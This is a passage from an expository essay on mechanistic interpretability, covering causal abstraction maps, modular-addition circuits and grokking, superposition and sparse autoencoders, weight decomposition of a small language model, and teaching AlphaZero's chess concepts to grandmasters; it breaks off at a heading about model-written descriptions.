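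As the hidden layers grew from two units each to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, though going beyond four gates made no clear further difference. Perhaps sharing units among many tasks leaves less room for alternative explanations. But in a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

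Whether it matters that a network has many readings depends on what we want from an explanation. Méloux and colleagues point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different things but make the same predictions. Someone who only wants to predict and control a network may not care which of 45,543 readings they have, but they will care if they want to know whether a unit means "both" or "at least one". Choosing the smallest circuit didn't single out one explanation in Méloux and colleagues' experiments, and one extra unit seems a poor reason to reject an otherwise good candidate.

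### Limiting the map

A common response to the theorem is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. This has some justification, because each unit starts by taking a weighted sum of the previous layer and so can easily use information that lies along a direction. A network might need several more layers to use information that only a complicated map can extract. According to Geiger, Harding and Icard, nobody had yet found a causal variable in a pretrained large language model that needed a non-linear map.

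Some smaller networks have variables that a linear map would miss. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite work by Csordás and colleagues on networks trained to repeat a sequence of symbols. These networks use the direction of a pattern to store a symbol's identity and the pattern's size to store the symbol's position in the sequence. Allowing only linear maps therefore assumes something about how networks store information, and a method that relies on that assumption can't test it.

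Linear maps can also produce false matches. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some link causally unrelated features in a way that imitates the variable a researcher is looking for. In one example, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Rotations alone could not recover meaningful representations in tasks that needed a more flexible map, but adding a further linear step made spurious pathways more likely.

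*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) lists three other precautions. Researchers can require the variables to occupy separate parts of the system, penalize maps that ignore real causal influences, and intervene on several variables at once. These precautions reduce the risk of contrived maps but don't remove it. Researchers had faced the same difficulty earlier with probes. A powerful probe may learn the property itself instead of finding it in the network, and according to Sutter and colleagues, researchers never settled how powerful a probe should be.

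### Asking what the states stand for

Defenders of the semantic view can exclude contrived maps in a different way. If we already know what a network's states stand for, we can reject any map that assigns them to the wrong variables. This is an advantage over a purely causal account, but only if we know what the states stand for from something other than the map.

Harding's first two tests, for information and use, are not enough here. In the proof, the coordinate for the first pair carries perfect information about whether those objects are the same, and swapping it changes the answer as it should. The coordinate seems to pass both tests, although the map is responsible for both results.

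A theory based on selection does better with random networks. If a state stands for whatever training selected it to indicate, then the states of an untrained network stand for nothing, and we can dismiss the 80 percent and 100 percent scores. The theory helps less with the task about three pairs, because ordinary training rewards right answers and both algorithms give the same ones. We can't tell from the reward alone which intermediate variables training favoured, so we would have to look at how the network works, which was the original problem.

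### Predicting what happens next

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem's conclusion. They are inclined to say that a network does implement every algorithm that some map can match to it, because the map would in principle let someone control the network in the algorithm's terms. They suggest reading the proof as a method for such control. But they deny that every true claim of this kind explains much. We usually want to know what a system will do with inputs nobody has tried, or after more training, and a contrived map is unlikely to help us predict this.

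Sutter and colleagues have evidence for this from the sentence-completion task. In their main experiments, they tested the map on new sentences that reused names from the map's training. When they used different names for training and testing, the flexible map no longer worked on the 410-million-parameter model with random weights. On the trained model it still worked perfectly, and a rotation worked reasonably well. The map for the random model had apparently depended on the particular names, whereas the trained model handled new names the same way as old ones.

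The choice of new inputs matters. On the matching-pairs task, the map for the untrained network scored over 80 percent on new objects because these were random lists of numbers, like the ones in its training examples. The names were a better test because they differed in a way that shouldn't affect the algorithm but did affect the map. For the small XOR network, there are hardly any new inputs to try, since it has only four apart from added noise, and all 45,543 readings get all four right.

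A good match should also help us predict when a network will fail. Geiger, Harding and Icard report that Huang and colleagues (2025) used only linear maps to locate causal variables in language models, then used those variables to predict the models' answers on altered versions of a task. For example, the task might be to say whether a price lies between two numbers, with the price in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. The currency doesn't affect the comparison, but it could cause a model to answer incorrectly. The variables helped predict answers in cases where other methods could fail. Roughly, the models were right when they processed the new input with an algorithm they already used.

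This standard is more useful than a perfect score on familiar inputs, and it doesn't require deciding in advance whether the right map is linear. But it makes the quality of an explanation depend partly on us, since we choose which new cases we care about. Geiger, Harding and Icard also accept this, and think the right restrictions on maps may well differ between brains and artificial networks, and between tasks.

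### Labels that can't be wrong

Ma and Kanai resist the further conclusion that computation exists only relative to an observer. Their subject is consciousness, but their argument about implementation doesn't depend on it. Calling a high voltage "1" is arbitrary, and no experiment could show that the name is wrong. But the circuit determines whether that voltage opens the next gate. The choice of where the system ends, which variables describe it and which interventions to consider falls between these two cases. Scientists make that choice, but it can be mistaken, because it leads to predictions that interventions may contradict. Once they have made it, the system's responses determine the right level of detail, for instance the level at which interventions are most informative about what happens next.

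This is a good answer to Putnam, because relabeling the rock's states changes no prediction about the rock, so the labels add nothing. It is a weaker answer to the theorem. Besides renaming states, a contrived alignment map changes which interventions we perform, and its predictions about those interventions come true. A choice of variables can therefore be thoroughly misleading even when its predictions hold in every experiment on the inputs at hand.

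Ma and Kanai acknowledge that the independence from the observer they claim depends on an empirically disciplined choice of variables. They could reject the map for the random language model because it failed with new names. Once we have fixed a network's variables in this way, it is a fact about the network that one algorithm predicts the effects of interventions and another doesn't, whatever anyone calls its states.

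## A network that adds numbers on a circle

If it is 9 o'clock now, it will be 2 o'clock in five hours, so on a clock 9 + 5 = 2. Each hour is 30 degrees, which puts 9 at 270 degrees and 5 at 150. They add up to 420 degrees, which is one full turn plus 60 degrees, the position of 2 o'clock. Mathematicians call this modular addition, here with a modulus of 12. The studies of matching pairs began with an algorithm and searched for it in a network. Researchers studying modular addition instead analyzed a trained network and found an algorithm they hadn't expected.

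### From memorized sums to new ones

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, so that 100 + 20 = 7. They trained it on 30 percent of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the rest.

The network receives the numbers as 113 separate symbols, and nothing in the input shows that 5 comes after 4. It turns each symbol into a list of 128 numbers, called an embedding. A mechanism called attention combines the embeddings of the two inputs, and a layer of 512 hidden units processes the result. The last weights give each of the 113 possible answers a score, and the one with the highest score is the network's answer.

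The network soon got every training sum right but did badly on the others, so it had apparently just memorized the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other sums rose to nearly 100 percent. Researchers call this kind of late jump grokking.

### Adding angles

The algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found has three steps, which also work on an ordinary clock.

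1. Look up the position of each number on the circle. The cosine of its angle says how far the position is above the centre, and the sine says how far it is to the right. For 9 these are 0 and −1, and for 5 they are −0.87 and 0.5.
2. Combine the positions using the angle-addition formulas, cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B and sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B. The results are 0.5 and 0.87, which is the position of 2 o'clock.
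3. Give each possible answer C the score cos(A + B − C). This is 1 for 2 o'clock, 0.87 for 1 and 3 o'clock, and −1 for 8 o'clock.

With 113 positions on the circle, the right answer's neighbours would score 0.998, which is uncomfortably close to 1. The network therefore uses five circles. On a circle of frequency k, adding 1 to a number moves it k/113 of a full turn, and the five frequencies are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. An answer that is wrong by 8 still scores 0.998 on the first circle, because 8 × 14 = 112, almost exactly one turn. On the second circle, however, it scores −0.99. If all five count equally, its total is about 1.4, and the right answer's total is 5. In general, the score for an answer c is

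Σₖ αₖ cos(wₖ(a + b − c)), where wₖ = 2πk/113

and αₖ is the weight of each circle.

This formula accounts for 95 percent of the variation in the network's scores. The ablations are stronger evidence. When Nanda and colleagues removed any one of the five frequencies from the scores, the network's error rose significantly. When they kept only the five, the error fell by 70 percent. They also found ten directions in the hidden layer, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Keeping only these directions halved the error, while removing them made the network worse than one that gives every answer the same probability. Harding's test of use requires this kind of selective removal.

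### What the units look like without the algorithm

Suppose someone had studied the hidden units as the researcher in the BERT example did, by collecting the inputs that activate them most. With the second number held fixed, a unit of frequency 42 might be most active when the first number is 0, 8, 35, 43, 70, 78 or 105. If we multiply each of these seemingly unrelated numbers by 42 and subtract multiples of 113, we get 0, 110, 1, 111, 2, 112 and 3, which are neighbours on the circle.

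In the real network, a formula with a single frequency accounted for more than 85 percent of the variation in 433 of the 512 units. Replacing those units' activations with the formula's values raised the error by only 3 percent and didn't change the accuracy.

So these units have content that we can state, but it is mathematical, as Egan would expect. A unit might hold a mixture of waves that includes the cosine of 42 times the sum, shifted by some angle. This quantity is of little interest alone, but it makes sense as a step in a procedure that later compares the sum with each possible answer.

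Nanda and colleagues described what enters the hidden layer and what later weights read from it, but not how its units turn one into the other. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, explain this for similar networks whose attention is fixed. They compare the layer to someone estimating the area under a curve by adding up thin rectangles, with each unit supplying one rectangle. For each frequency, the units together approximate the integral

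∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

over a full turn, where φ is an angle that differs from unit to unit. The weights leading out of a unit are shifted by twice the angle of those leading in, as the formula requires. Yip and colleagues used this account to prove limits on the layer's error without running every sum, and found the same pattern in another 150 networks.

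*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the units as noisy voters. In its idealized network, the votes don't cancel perfectly, which leaves smaller peaks at twice each input. With a modulus of 23 and inputs 3 and 10, the right answer, 13, scores 10.5 on a suitable scale, while 6 and 20 score 4.75 and everything else scores −1. When the researchers replaced the ReLU function in a trained network with squaring, the network still got every sum right, but with cubing its accuracy fell to about 4 percent. So the exact activation of a unit matters less than certain symmetries in how the whole group responds.

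### Before the jump

Nanda and colleagues tracked the algorithm during training by measuring how much the network relied on the five frequencies. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorized the training sums. Between then and pass 9,400, removing the five frequencies did more and more damage to its answers on those sums, although its accuracy on new sums hardly changed. That accuracy jumped only afterwards, as the memorized solution faded. Training included weight decay, which steadily shrinks all weights, and the circular algorithm works with smaller weights than memorization does. Without weight decay or something similar, the late jump did not occur.

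For thousands of passes, then, the network contained states that belonged to a working procedure, although its answers to new sums showed almost no sign of it. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) reports a more extreme case. Wrong answers in the training data had kept some networks from generalizing, and their accuracy was 0.40 percent. Idealized networks built with the wave positions from those networks' weights reached 95.8 percent. The paper concludes that grokking sharpens an algorithm already there. This may be too strong, since the researchers supplied the clean waves, which may account for some of the accuracy.

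According to He and colleagues, each unit starts with a random mixture of all frequencies, which grow at different rates during training. The frequency that starts out large, with its incoming and outgoing waves well aligned, grows fastest and eventually dominates. The cosine a unit ends up carrying therefore depends largely on its random starting weights.

### Clocks and pizzas

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued that some networks add in a different way. They called Nanda and colleagues' algorithm the clock and the other the pizza. The clock must multiply cosines and sines, whereas the pizza needs only averages and absolute values, which ReLU units can compute easily.

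This method adds 9 and 5 by taking the point halfway between them on the clock face, which lies inside the circle in the direction of 7 o'clock, at 210 degrees. Doubling the angle gives 420 degrees, which is again 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. The midpoints of all pairs that add up to 2 lie on the line through 1 and 7 o'clock, so the network only has to determine which slice of the pizza the midpoint is in.

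The method fails when two numbers are opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. Even for other pairs, the score is weaker the further apart the numbers are:

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c))

The second factor is the clock's score, and the first depends on the distance between the inputs.

Zhong and colleagues tested this on networks with a modulus of 59. In one with constant attention, which always gives both inputs the same weight, the score of the right answer depended on the distance between the inputs. When they kept only one of its circles, accuracy fell to 32.8 percent, and the network failed at particular distances. When they kept three, accuracy was 91.4 percent. A network with ordinary attention got every sum right with three circles, and its accuracy didn't depend on distance. Changing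 the strength of attention or the number of units could switch a network from one algorithm to the other, and some networks seemed to use both.

As with the hand-built network for matching pairs, whether an internal state is responsible for these failures depends on what it represents, in this case the midpoint or the sum.

### Two algorithms or one?

For a single circle, the pizza formula accounted for about 99 percent of the variation in the first network's scores, and the clock formula for about 75 percent. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the formulas overlap. According to *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), the terms of the clock formula account for 81 percent of the variation even in artificial scores made with the pizza formula. A more informative test is whether adding the pizza terms to the clock terms improves the fit. In that paper's networks, the pizza terms improved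 it very little, so the scores were clock-like.

Clock-like scores don't prove that a network works like a clock inside, though. Yip and colleagues found that pizza networks also have weaker circles at twice the main frequencies. Two numbers opposite each other on one circle fall on the same spot when the frequency doubles, so the second circle can handle the pairs that the first can't. This makes the combined scores look more like a clock's.

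*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) treats both algorithms as versions of a more general one. It resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In a network, each frequency similarly narrows down the answer to a set of numbers, and only the right answer fits all the sets well. The list 0, 8, 35, 43, 70, 78, 105, which looked random, is such a set. McCracken and colleagues call it an approximate coset.

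This doesn't conflict with Zhong and colleagues, because a general algorithm can have different implementations. A later paper does conflict with them. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) trained 703 networks of each of four designs and also examined two of the networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In the supposed clock network, the inputs to the hidden units formed the same disc of midpoints as in the pizza network. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock representation "does not occur naturally in practice". Only a design that kept the two embeddings separate produced a different shape, a doughnut-shaped surface that records both positions. They note that flattening this surface in a certain way gives the disc, and they see all four designs as taking different routes from the same surface to the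 same circle of answers.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues call the supposed clock and pizza designs nearly the same but not identical. In networks with ordinary attention, a few units also carried a wave that depends on the sum itself, as units in a clock design would. The designs still differed strongly on one of Zhong and colleagues' two measures.

Part of this disagreement is about description. Everyone accepts that the networks place numbers on circles and score answers by how well they match the sum, and "rectangles", "votes" and "approximate cosets" can all be accurate descriptions of the same units. But whether a network multiplies or averages first is a question about what it computes, because the two methods produce different intermediate states and, with a single circle, different mistakes. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues have good evidence that averaging is much more common at the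 first hidden layer than the earlier work suggested.

### Is this case typical?

In a later review of *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, the online write-up that preceded the paper, Nanda says that the modular addition network was "unusually easy" to interpret because it was small and its task was clean. Some details remained unclear. McCracken and colleagues, for example, don't know why adding a layer or a trainable embedding makes networks use far fewer frequencies.

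It also helped that mathematicians already had Fourier analysis, which breaks a pattern into waves and suits addition on a circle. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) notes that earlier theoretical work on how such networks learn assumed that waves were relevant. Multiplication shows what can happen when researchers choose the wrong waves. Earlier studies had found that networks trained on modular multiplication used every frequency, with no clear pattern. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, trained one with a modulus of 113 and got the same result when the numbers were in their usual order. None of the network's 512 hidden units had more than 85 percent of its activity at one frequency.

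Nguyen then reordered the numbers as powers of 3, so that multiplying two numbers became adding their exponents. With a modulus of 7, the powers from 3⁰ to 3⁵ are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. To multiply 2 by 6, we add their exponents, 2 + 3 = 5, and look up 3⁵, which is 5. Multiplying directly gives the same answer, because 2 × 6 = 12 and 12 − 7 = 5. With a modulus of 113, the powers of 3 run through every number from 1 to 112. In that order, 496 of the 512 units passed the same test, and the embeddings mainly used four frequencies.

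The reordering did not change the units' activations or effects, so the earlier failure to read them, when they looked like noise, was no evidence that they lacked content. Nguyen took the ordering from the arithmetic of the task, and it made nearly all the units regular at once. This addresses the worry that a clever enough ordering could make any unit look regular.

Similar states also occur outside these small networks. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found them in an image-generating model that adds numbers shown as pictures. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) proposes that language models represent a number on a helix, which combines its size with its position on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. According to *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), the language model Llama-3.1-8B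 uses the same base-10 addition mechanism for months, weekdays and hours. *Artificial Unintelligence* (2026) reports that this mechanism has 28 hidden units, all in one layer.

These tasks are all arithmetic or close to it. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) calls Fourier transforms "elegant, but specific to the modular addition task". Most of what language models do, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical, has no known mathematical structure from which a researcher could derive the right order for the inputs. Nobody has a comparable ordering of English sentences to try on the unit in the BERT example, and there may not be one.

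## Features without descriptions in language models

The unit in BERT that responds to a question, two lines of a recipe and a remark about the weather may be hard to describe because it helps represent several features. Many units in language models respond to unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has units, which is possible as long as few of them are active at once. If this explanation is right, researchers should look for features in directions, which combine many units. Some directions may be easy to name even though the units aren't.

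### Six features in four units

A layer with only four units could track six features of a text by using a different pair of units for each.

| Text | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| question | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| recipe | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| weather | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| law | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| computer code | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| football | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A later unit can detect questions by computing ReLU(u₁ + u₂ − 1), where u₁ and u₂ are the activations of the first two units. The result is 1 for a question and 0 for each of the other five kinds of text. Unit 1 is on for questions, recipes and the weather, so someone looking for what those texts have in common would find nothing.

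The scheme fails when several features are active together. For a recipe that is also about the law, the activations add up to 1, 1, 2, 0, and the question detector gives a false positive. In a larger layer where each feature uses 5 of 100 units, two randomly chosen sets share a quarter of a unit on average, so several features can be active before the detectors become unreliable. Most texts have only a few of the features that a language model might need to track, so the scheme makes good use of a limited number of units.

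Three detectors depend on unit 1 in this layer, so it is a computational state by any causal standard. But the contents we can name belong to pairs of units, much as Chalmers and Smolensky expected of distributed representations.

### How a sparse autoencoder looks for directions

We chose the pairs in the example, so we know where the features are. In a trained network, researchers often search for them with a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that rewrites a layer's activations as a longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild the activations from the list. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the two steps as:

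f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here x is the layer's activations, f is the longer list, σ is a function such as ReLU, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Each number in f measures one direction, and the matching column of W_dec contains what that direction adds to the activations.

An ideal autoencoder for the four-unit layer would have six numbers in f. The number for questions would use the weights 1, 1, 0, 0 and a bias of −1, the same as the detector above. For the activations 1, 0, 1, 0, only the number for recipes would be above zero, and the decoder would rebuild the activations from it.

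Training makes x̂ as close to x as possible and penalizes the autoencoder for using many numbers at once. Without that penalty, it could copy the four activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) points out that this training does not reward directions for being readable to people.

After a direction has been found, a person or a language model labels it by looking at the texts that activate it most and writing down what they share. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) describes a detection test in which a language model gets the label and a new text, and has to decide whether the text activates the direction. Another test, intruder detection, needs no label. A language model sees several texts that activate a direction and one that doesn't, and has to find the odd one out.

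A high score on either test shows that a direction responds to a recognizable kind of text, but not what the network uses it for. Šekrst and Geld warn that a label can score well by describing something that merely accompanies what the direction responds to, as redness accompanies ripeness in some apples. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, add that labels can score highly even on random structure.

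Interventions provide better evidence for a feature's label. Šekrst and Geld describe an experiment by Jack Lindsey and colleagues, who asked the language model Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A feature they had labeled "Texas" became active before the model answered "Austin". When they suppressed it and activated a California feature instead, the model answered "Sacramento". They found these features in a substitute network trained to imitate the model, but they observed the effect in the model itself. This is good evidence for the label "Texas", although it doesn't show how many other directions would pass the same test.

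### The counter in a loop

Some interpretability researchers have warned against concluding from the success of such experiments that a long enough list of labeled directions would describe everything a model does. A network might compute entirely with directions, more of them than it has units, even if many of them match nothing a person would recognize in a text.

A counter in an ordinary program shows how this could happen. Suppose a program calculates 2⁵ by starting from 1 and doubling it five times. It needs a variable that counts from 1 to 5 so that it stops after the fifth doubling. The variable has an obvious role, but when it holds 3, that value is neither an input (2 and 5) nor the output (32). Someone who collected all the inputs for which the variable reaches 3 would get every calculation with an exponent of 3 or more, and would learn very little from the list.

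Anyone who has read the program, though, can say that the counter holds the number of doublings so far. The example therefore shows that people may be unable to find a state's description by comparing inputs, which is how researchers usually label directions. It doesn't show that some computational states lack content, or even that their content can't be named. The cosines in the modular addition network likewise made sense only to someone who knew the algorithm.

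The philosopher Daniel Dennett raised a different problem for the idea of a complete list. He argued in *Styles of Mental Representation* that some knowledge is tacit, meaning that a system behaves as if it knows something that no part of it represents. A pocket calculator gives the same answer for 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 because of how its adding circuit works, but it contains no state that means "the order doesn't matter".

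Dennett thought that a system can't store all its knowledge as rules. If a chess program looks up a stored rule about how knights move, it also needs some way to apply the rule. A second stored rule could tell it how, but that rule would need to be applied too, so eventually some parts have to respond correctly without looking up a rule. Even a perfect list of a network's directions and their contents could therefore omit some of the network's knowledge, and reading all the states wouldn't necessarily explain the behaviour. This isn't a direct objection to the semantic view, which doesn't require every piece of knowledge to have its own state.

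### What the autoencoders leave out

Researchers usually score an autoencoder's reconstruction by how much of the variation in activations it captures. This score can be very misleading. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that autoencoders for the language model Qwen-2.5-7B captured 99.96 percent of the variation but missed 33 percent of what the paper calls content variance.

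This is possible because a single direction accounts for almost all the variation. If that direction has 99.9 percent of the variation, an autoencoder that rebuilds it perfectly but misses a third of everything else misses only 0.03 percent of the total. The paper calculates content variance without the dominant direction. With 64 directions active at a time, its standard autoencoders missed between 12 and 33 percent of the content variance across the models it tested.

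To test whether the part an autoencoder misses is just noise that the model ignores, researchers replace a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, which removes the missed part, and measure how well the model still predicts text. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier result for GPT-4. With one layer replaced by an autoencoder that had 16 million directions, the model predicted text only as well as it had after 10 percent of its training.

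That sounds worse than it is, because late in training a great deal of computing yields only a small improvement. Still, the missing part must include something the model uses. *Resurrecting the Salmon* calls it "dark matter" and suggests that much of it consists of further directions that the autoencoder didn't learn. It may also include structure that doesn't take the form of a few active directions. In either case, these activations have effects in the model, but nobody has isolated them well enough to try to label them.

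The directions that an autoencoder does find also have problems. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists directions that are never active, duplicates, and directions that change when training starts from different random numbers. Another problem is splitting. If a model stores an object's colour and shape separately, four colours and five shapes need nine directions. An autoencoder with spare capacity might instead learn a direction for each of the 20 combinations. All 20 would have clear labels, such as "red square", although the model has no separate state for red squares. This is the reverse of the problem with the BERT unit, because the description is clear but may match no part of the computation.

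### Reading a formula from the weights

An autoencoder learns from activations, so the directions it finds depend partly on how it was trained. Some researchers therefore start from the network's weights, which determine what the network does with any input.

*Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, 2025) studies small networks that compute logical formulas. One network had 16 on/off inputs, a single layer of 16 hidden units, and one output. The inputs formed eight pairs, such as inputs 3 and 11, and the network had to determine whether both inputs in at least one pair were on.

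They found that the network detected each pair with a group of hidden units, which they call a feature channel code. Six units had positive weights on both input 3 and input 11. Each computed roughly ReLU(x₃ + x₁₁ − b), where b was large enough that the unit stayed off unless both inputs were on. The groups overlapped. Unit 4, one of the six, also helped detect three other pairs.

Unit 4 can therefore be active when the answer is "no". It responds when inputs 3 and 4 are on because both have positive weights on it, even though they belong to different pairs. The network still answers correctly because inputs 3 and 4 share only two of these units, while inputs 3 and 11 share six. Another hidden unit also responds to inputs 3 and 4 and lowers the output.

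We could describe unit 4 by listing its four pairs, but the list is not very informative without the other units in each group. The groups are much easier to describe. Adler and colleagues could identify the pairs without running the network. They ignored the signs of the first layer's weights and matched each input with the one whose weights were most similar. This almost always recovered the whole formula if the network had been trained on enough examples to do its task well.

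The network also had twice as many hidden units as pairs, so it could have given each pair its own unit. Adler and colleagues suggest it didn't because overlapping solutions far outnumber separate ones, so training is more likely to reach an overlapping one. If they are right, a shortage of units isn't the only reason units do several jobs. But most of their evidence comes from networks with one hidden layer and purely logical tasks, and a language model has no short formula to check the answer against.

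### Taking a language model's weights apart

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the idea of starting from weights to a small but complete language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They split 24 of its weight matrices into simple pieces that approximately sum to the original weights. Each piece measures the matrix's input activations along one direction and adds to its output activations along one direction.

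There are endless ways to split a matrix like this. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for one in which the model needs as few pieces as possible at each position in a text. Removing any combination of the other pieces should leave the prediction unchanged. During training, they searched for the combinations whose removal did the most damage to the prediction. They allowed for 38,912 pieces, but the model used only about 10,000, and it needed an average of 205 at each position.

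They distinguish active pieces from causally important ones. A piece is active if the incoming activations have a large component along the direction it measures, and causally important if removing it would change the model's final output. An active piece may be causally unimportant because later parts of the network suppress its effect.

Two pieces can also cancel each other. If one adds 3 to an activation and another subtracts 3, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the activation. Bushnaq and colleagues count both as important, because an unimportant piece has to be removable on its own as well as together with others. This is sensible because a test that only removed both together would treat them as unimportant.

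Neither notion quite matches being part of the computation. When a machine adds 12 and 34, nothing carries from the units to the tens, so removing the carrying circuit wouldn't change the answer, but the circuit is still part of how the machine adds. Similarly, a piece of a model that doesn't matter for one sentence may still belong to the algorithm the model applies to every sentence.

Bushnaq and colleagues measured readability by intruder detection, with a language model as the judge and a chance score of 20 percent. The pieces scored about as well as features from transcoders, which are close relatives of sparse autoencoders and imitate what a layer does to its input. The scores rose sharply when a piece was counted as present only if its causal importance was above 0.1. So the texts for which a piece clearly matters have more in common than all the texts for which it has any measured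 importance.

Some pieces have simple descriptions. One is active on the word "it", and another on conjunctions such as "and" and "but". Others depend on position instead of meaning. Two of them tend to be active just after the first token (a word or part of a word) of a text, and the automatic labeling method apparently did not detect this pattern.

The clearest example of a role without a matching kind of text is a pair of pieces in the second layer's attention mechanism, which moves information between positions. One is causally important on 96.7 percent of tokens and the other on 99.8 percent, so listing the texts where they matter wouldn't help explain what they do. Together they make the model attend to the tokens just before the current one, and removing one of them greatly reduced this attention. Like the description of the loop counter, this description comes from the mechanism and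 not from a list of examples.

The decomposition also seems to avoid splitting. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available pieces from half to four times the original, the model still used between 6,500 and 7,000 of them (by a slightly different count). With transcoders, the number of features in use grew with the number available.

The weak point is how much worse the model predicts when it has to rely on the important pieces. In this table, lower prediction error is better, and the last column gives the share of its original training the model had completed when it performed equally well.

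| Pieces in use | Prediction error | Equivalent training |
|---|---|---|
| original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| all pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| unimportant pieces weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The supposedly unimportant pieces therefore contribute to the model's predictions. Weakening them in the most damaging way a search could find also broke the model completely. So the important pieces, though fairly readable, don't fully explain how even this small model predicts text.

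### Chess concepts taught without words

A state that has no name today might get one later. The most direct test of whether people can learn a network's unfamiliar concepts comes from chess. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) studied AlphaZero in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*. AlphaZero trained only by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player.

AlphaZero chooses moves by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Schut and colleagues compared the continuations it chose with worse ones that it had considered. For each comparison they looked for a direction v in the network such that

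v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ is the network's activations along the chosen continuation and z⁻ is its activations along the worse one. Such a direction might correspond to whatever made the chosen plan better.

Schut and colleagues kept one of these directions only if a weaker version of the network had not already learned the concept it represented but could learn it from examples. This test eliminated 97.6 percent of the directions. They then removed about a quarter of the rest because those directions were no more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones.

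Four grandmasters took part in the study. Each first solved puzzles that illustrated three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Each test had four puzzles per concept, so the published percentages correspond to these numbers:

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
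|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Altogether, the grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. This is encouraging, but the fourth player improved by only one puzzle, and the new puzzles may have been easier. No comparison group of grandmasters studied unrelated positions, so the players may have become better at guessing what AlphaZero would do in general, without learning the particular concepts. Schut and colleagues did make this comparison when they taught concepts to the weaker network, and examples of the concept helped much more than random positions.

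The grandmasters saw puzzles and their solutions, but no definition of the concept behind them. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop to attack a knight, which provoked a pawn move that weakened the opponent's position. Only then did it retreat the bishop to the square where the grandmaster had wanted to put it immediately. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's and exploiting weaknesses, a description that would fit many chess games. Yet the grandmaster solved none of the concept's four puzzles before seeing the solutions and two of four afterwards. Perhaps people can learn to recognize and use a concept that they can express only vaguely. If so, someone can read a state without being able to name what it stands for.

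Some of AlphaZero's knowledge may be tacit in Dennett's sense. For example, if AlphaZero prefers a move because its search through thousands of positions favoured that move, there may be no direction in the network that represents this reason.

### New words

If the problem is a lack of vocabulary, we could invent words. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes new words for machine concepts that people lack and for human concepts that we want machines to learn. A good new word would be general enough to use in many situations but specific enough to be informative.

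This requirement rules out names like "blick", which only label whatever a unit does. Hewitt and colleagues demonstrated two new words that control a language model, one that sets the length of its answers and one that makes them more varied. But people already understood length and variety, so these examples show that a model can learn a new word for a human idea. Giving people a word for something that only the model has is harder, and these examples don't show that it can be done.

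### Descriptions written by a model

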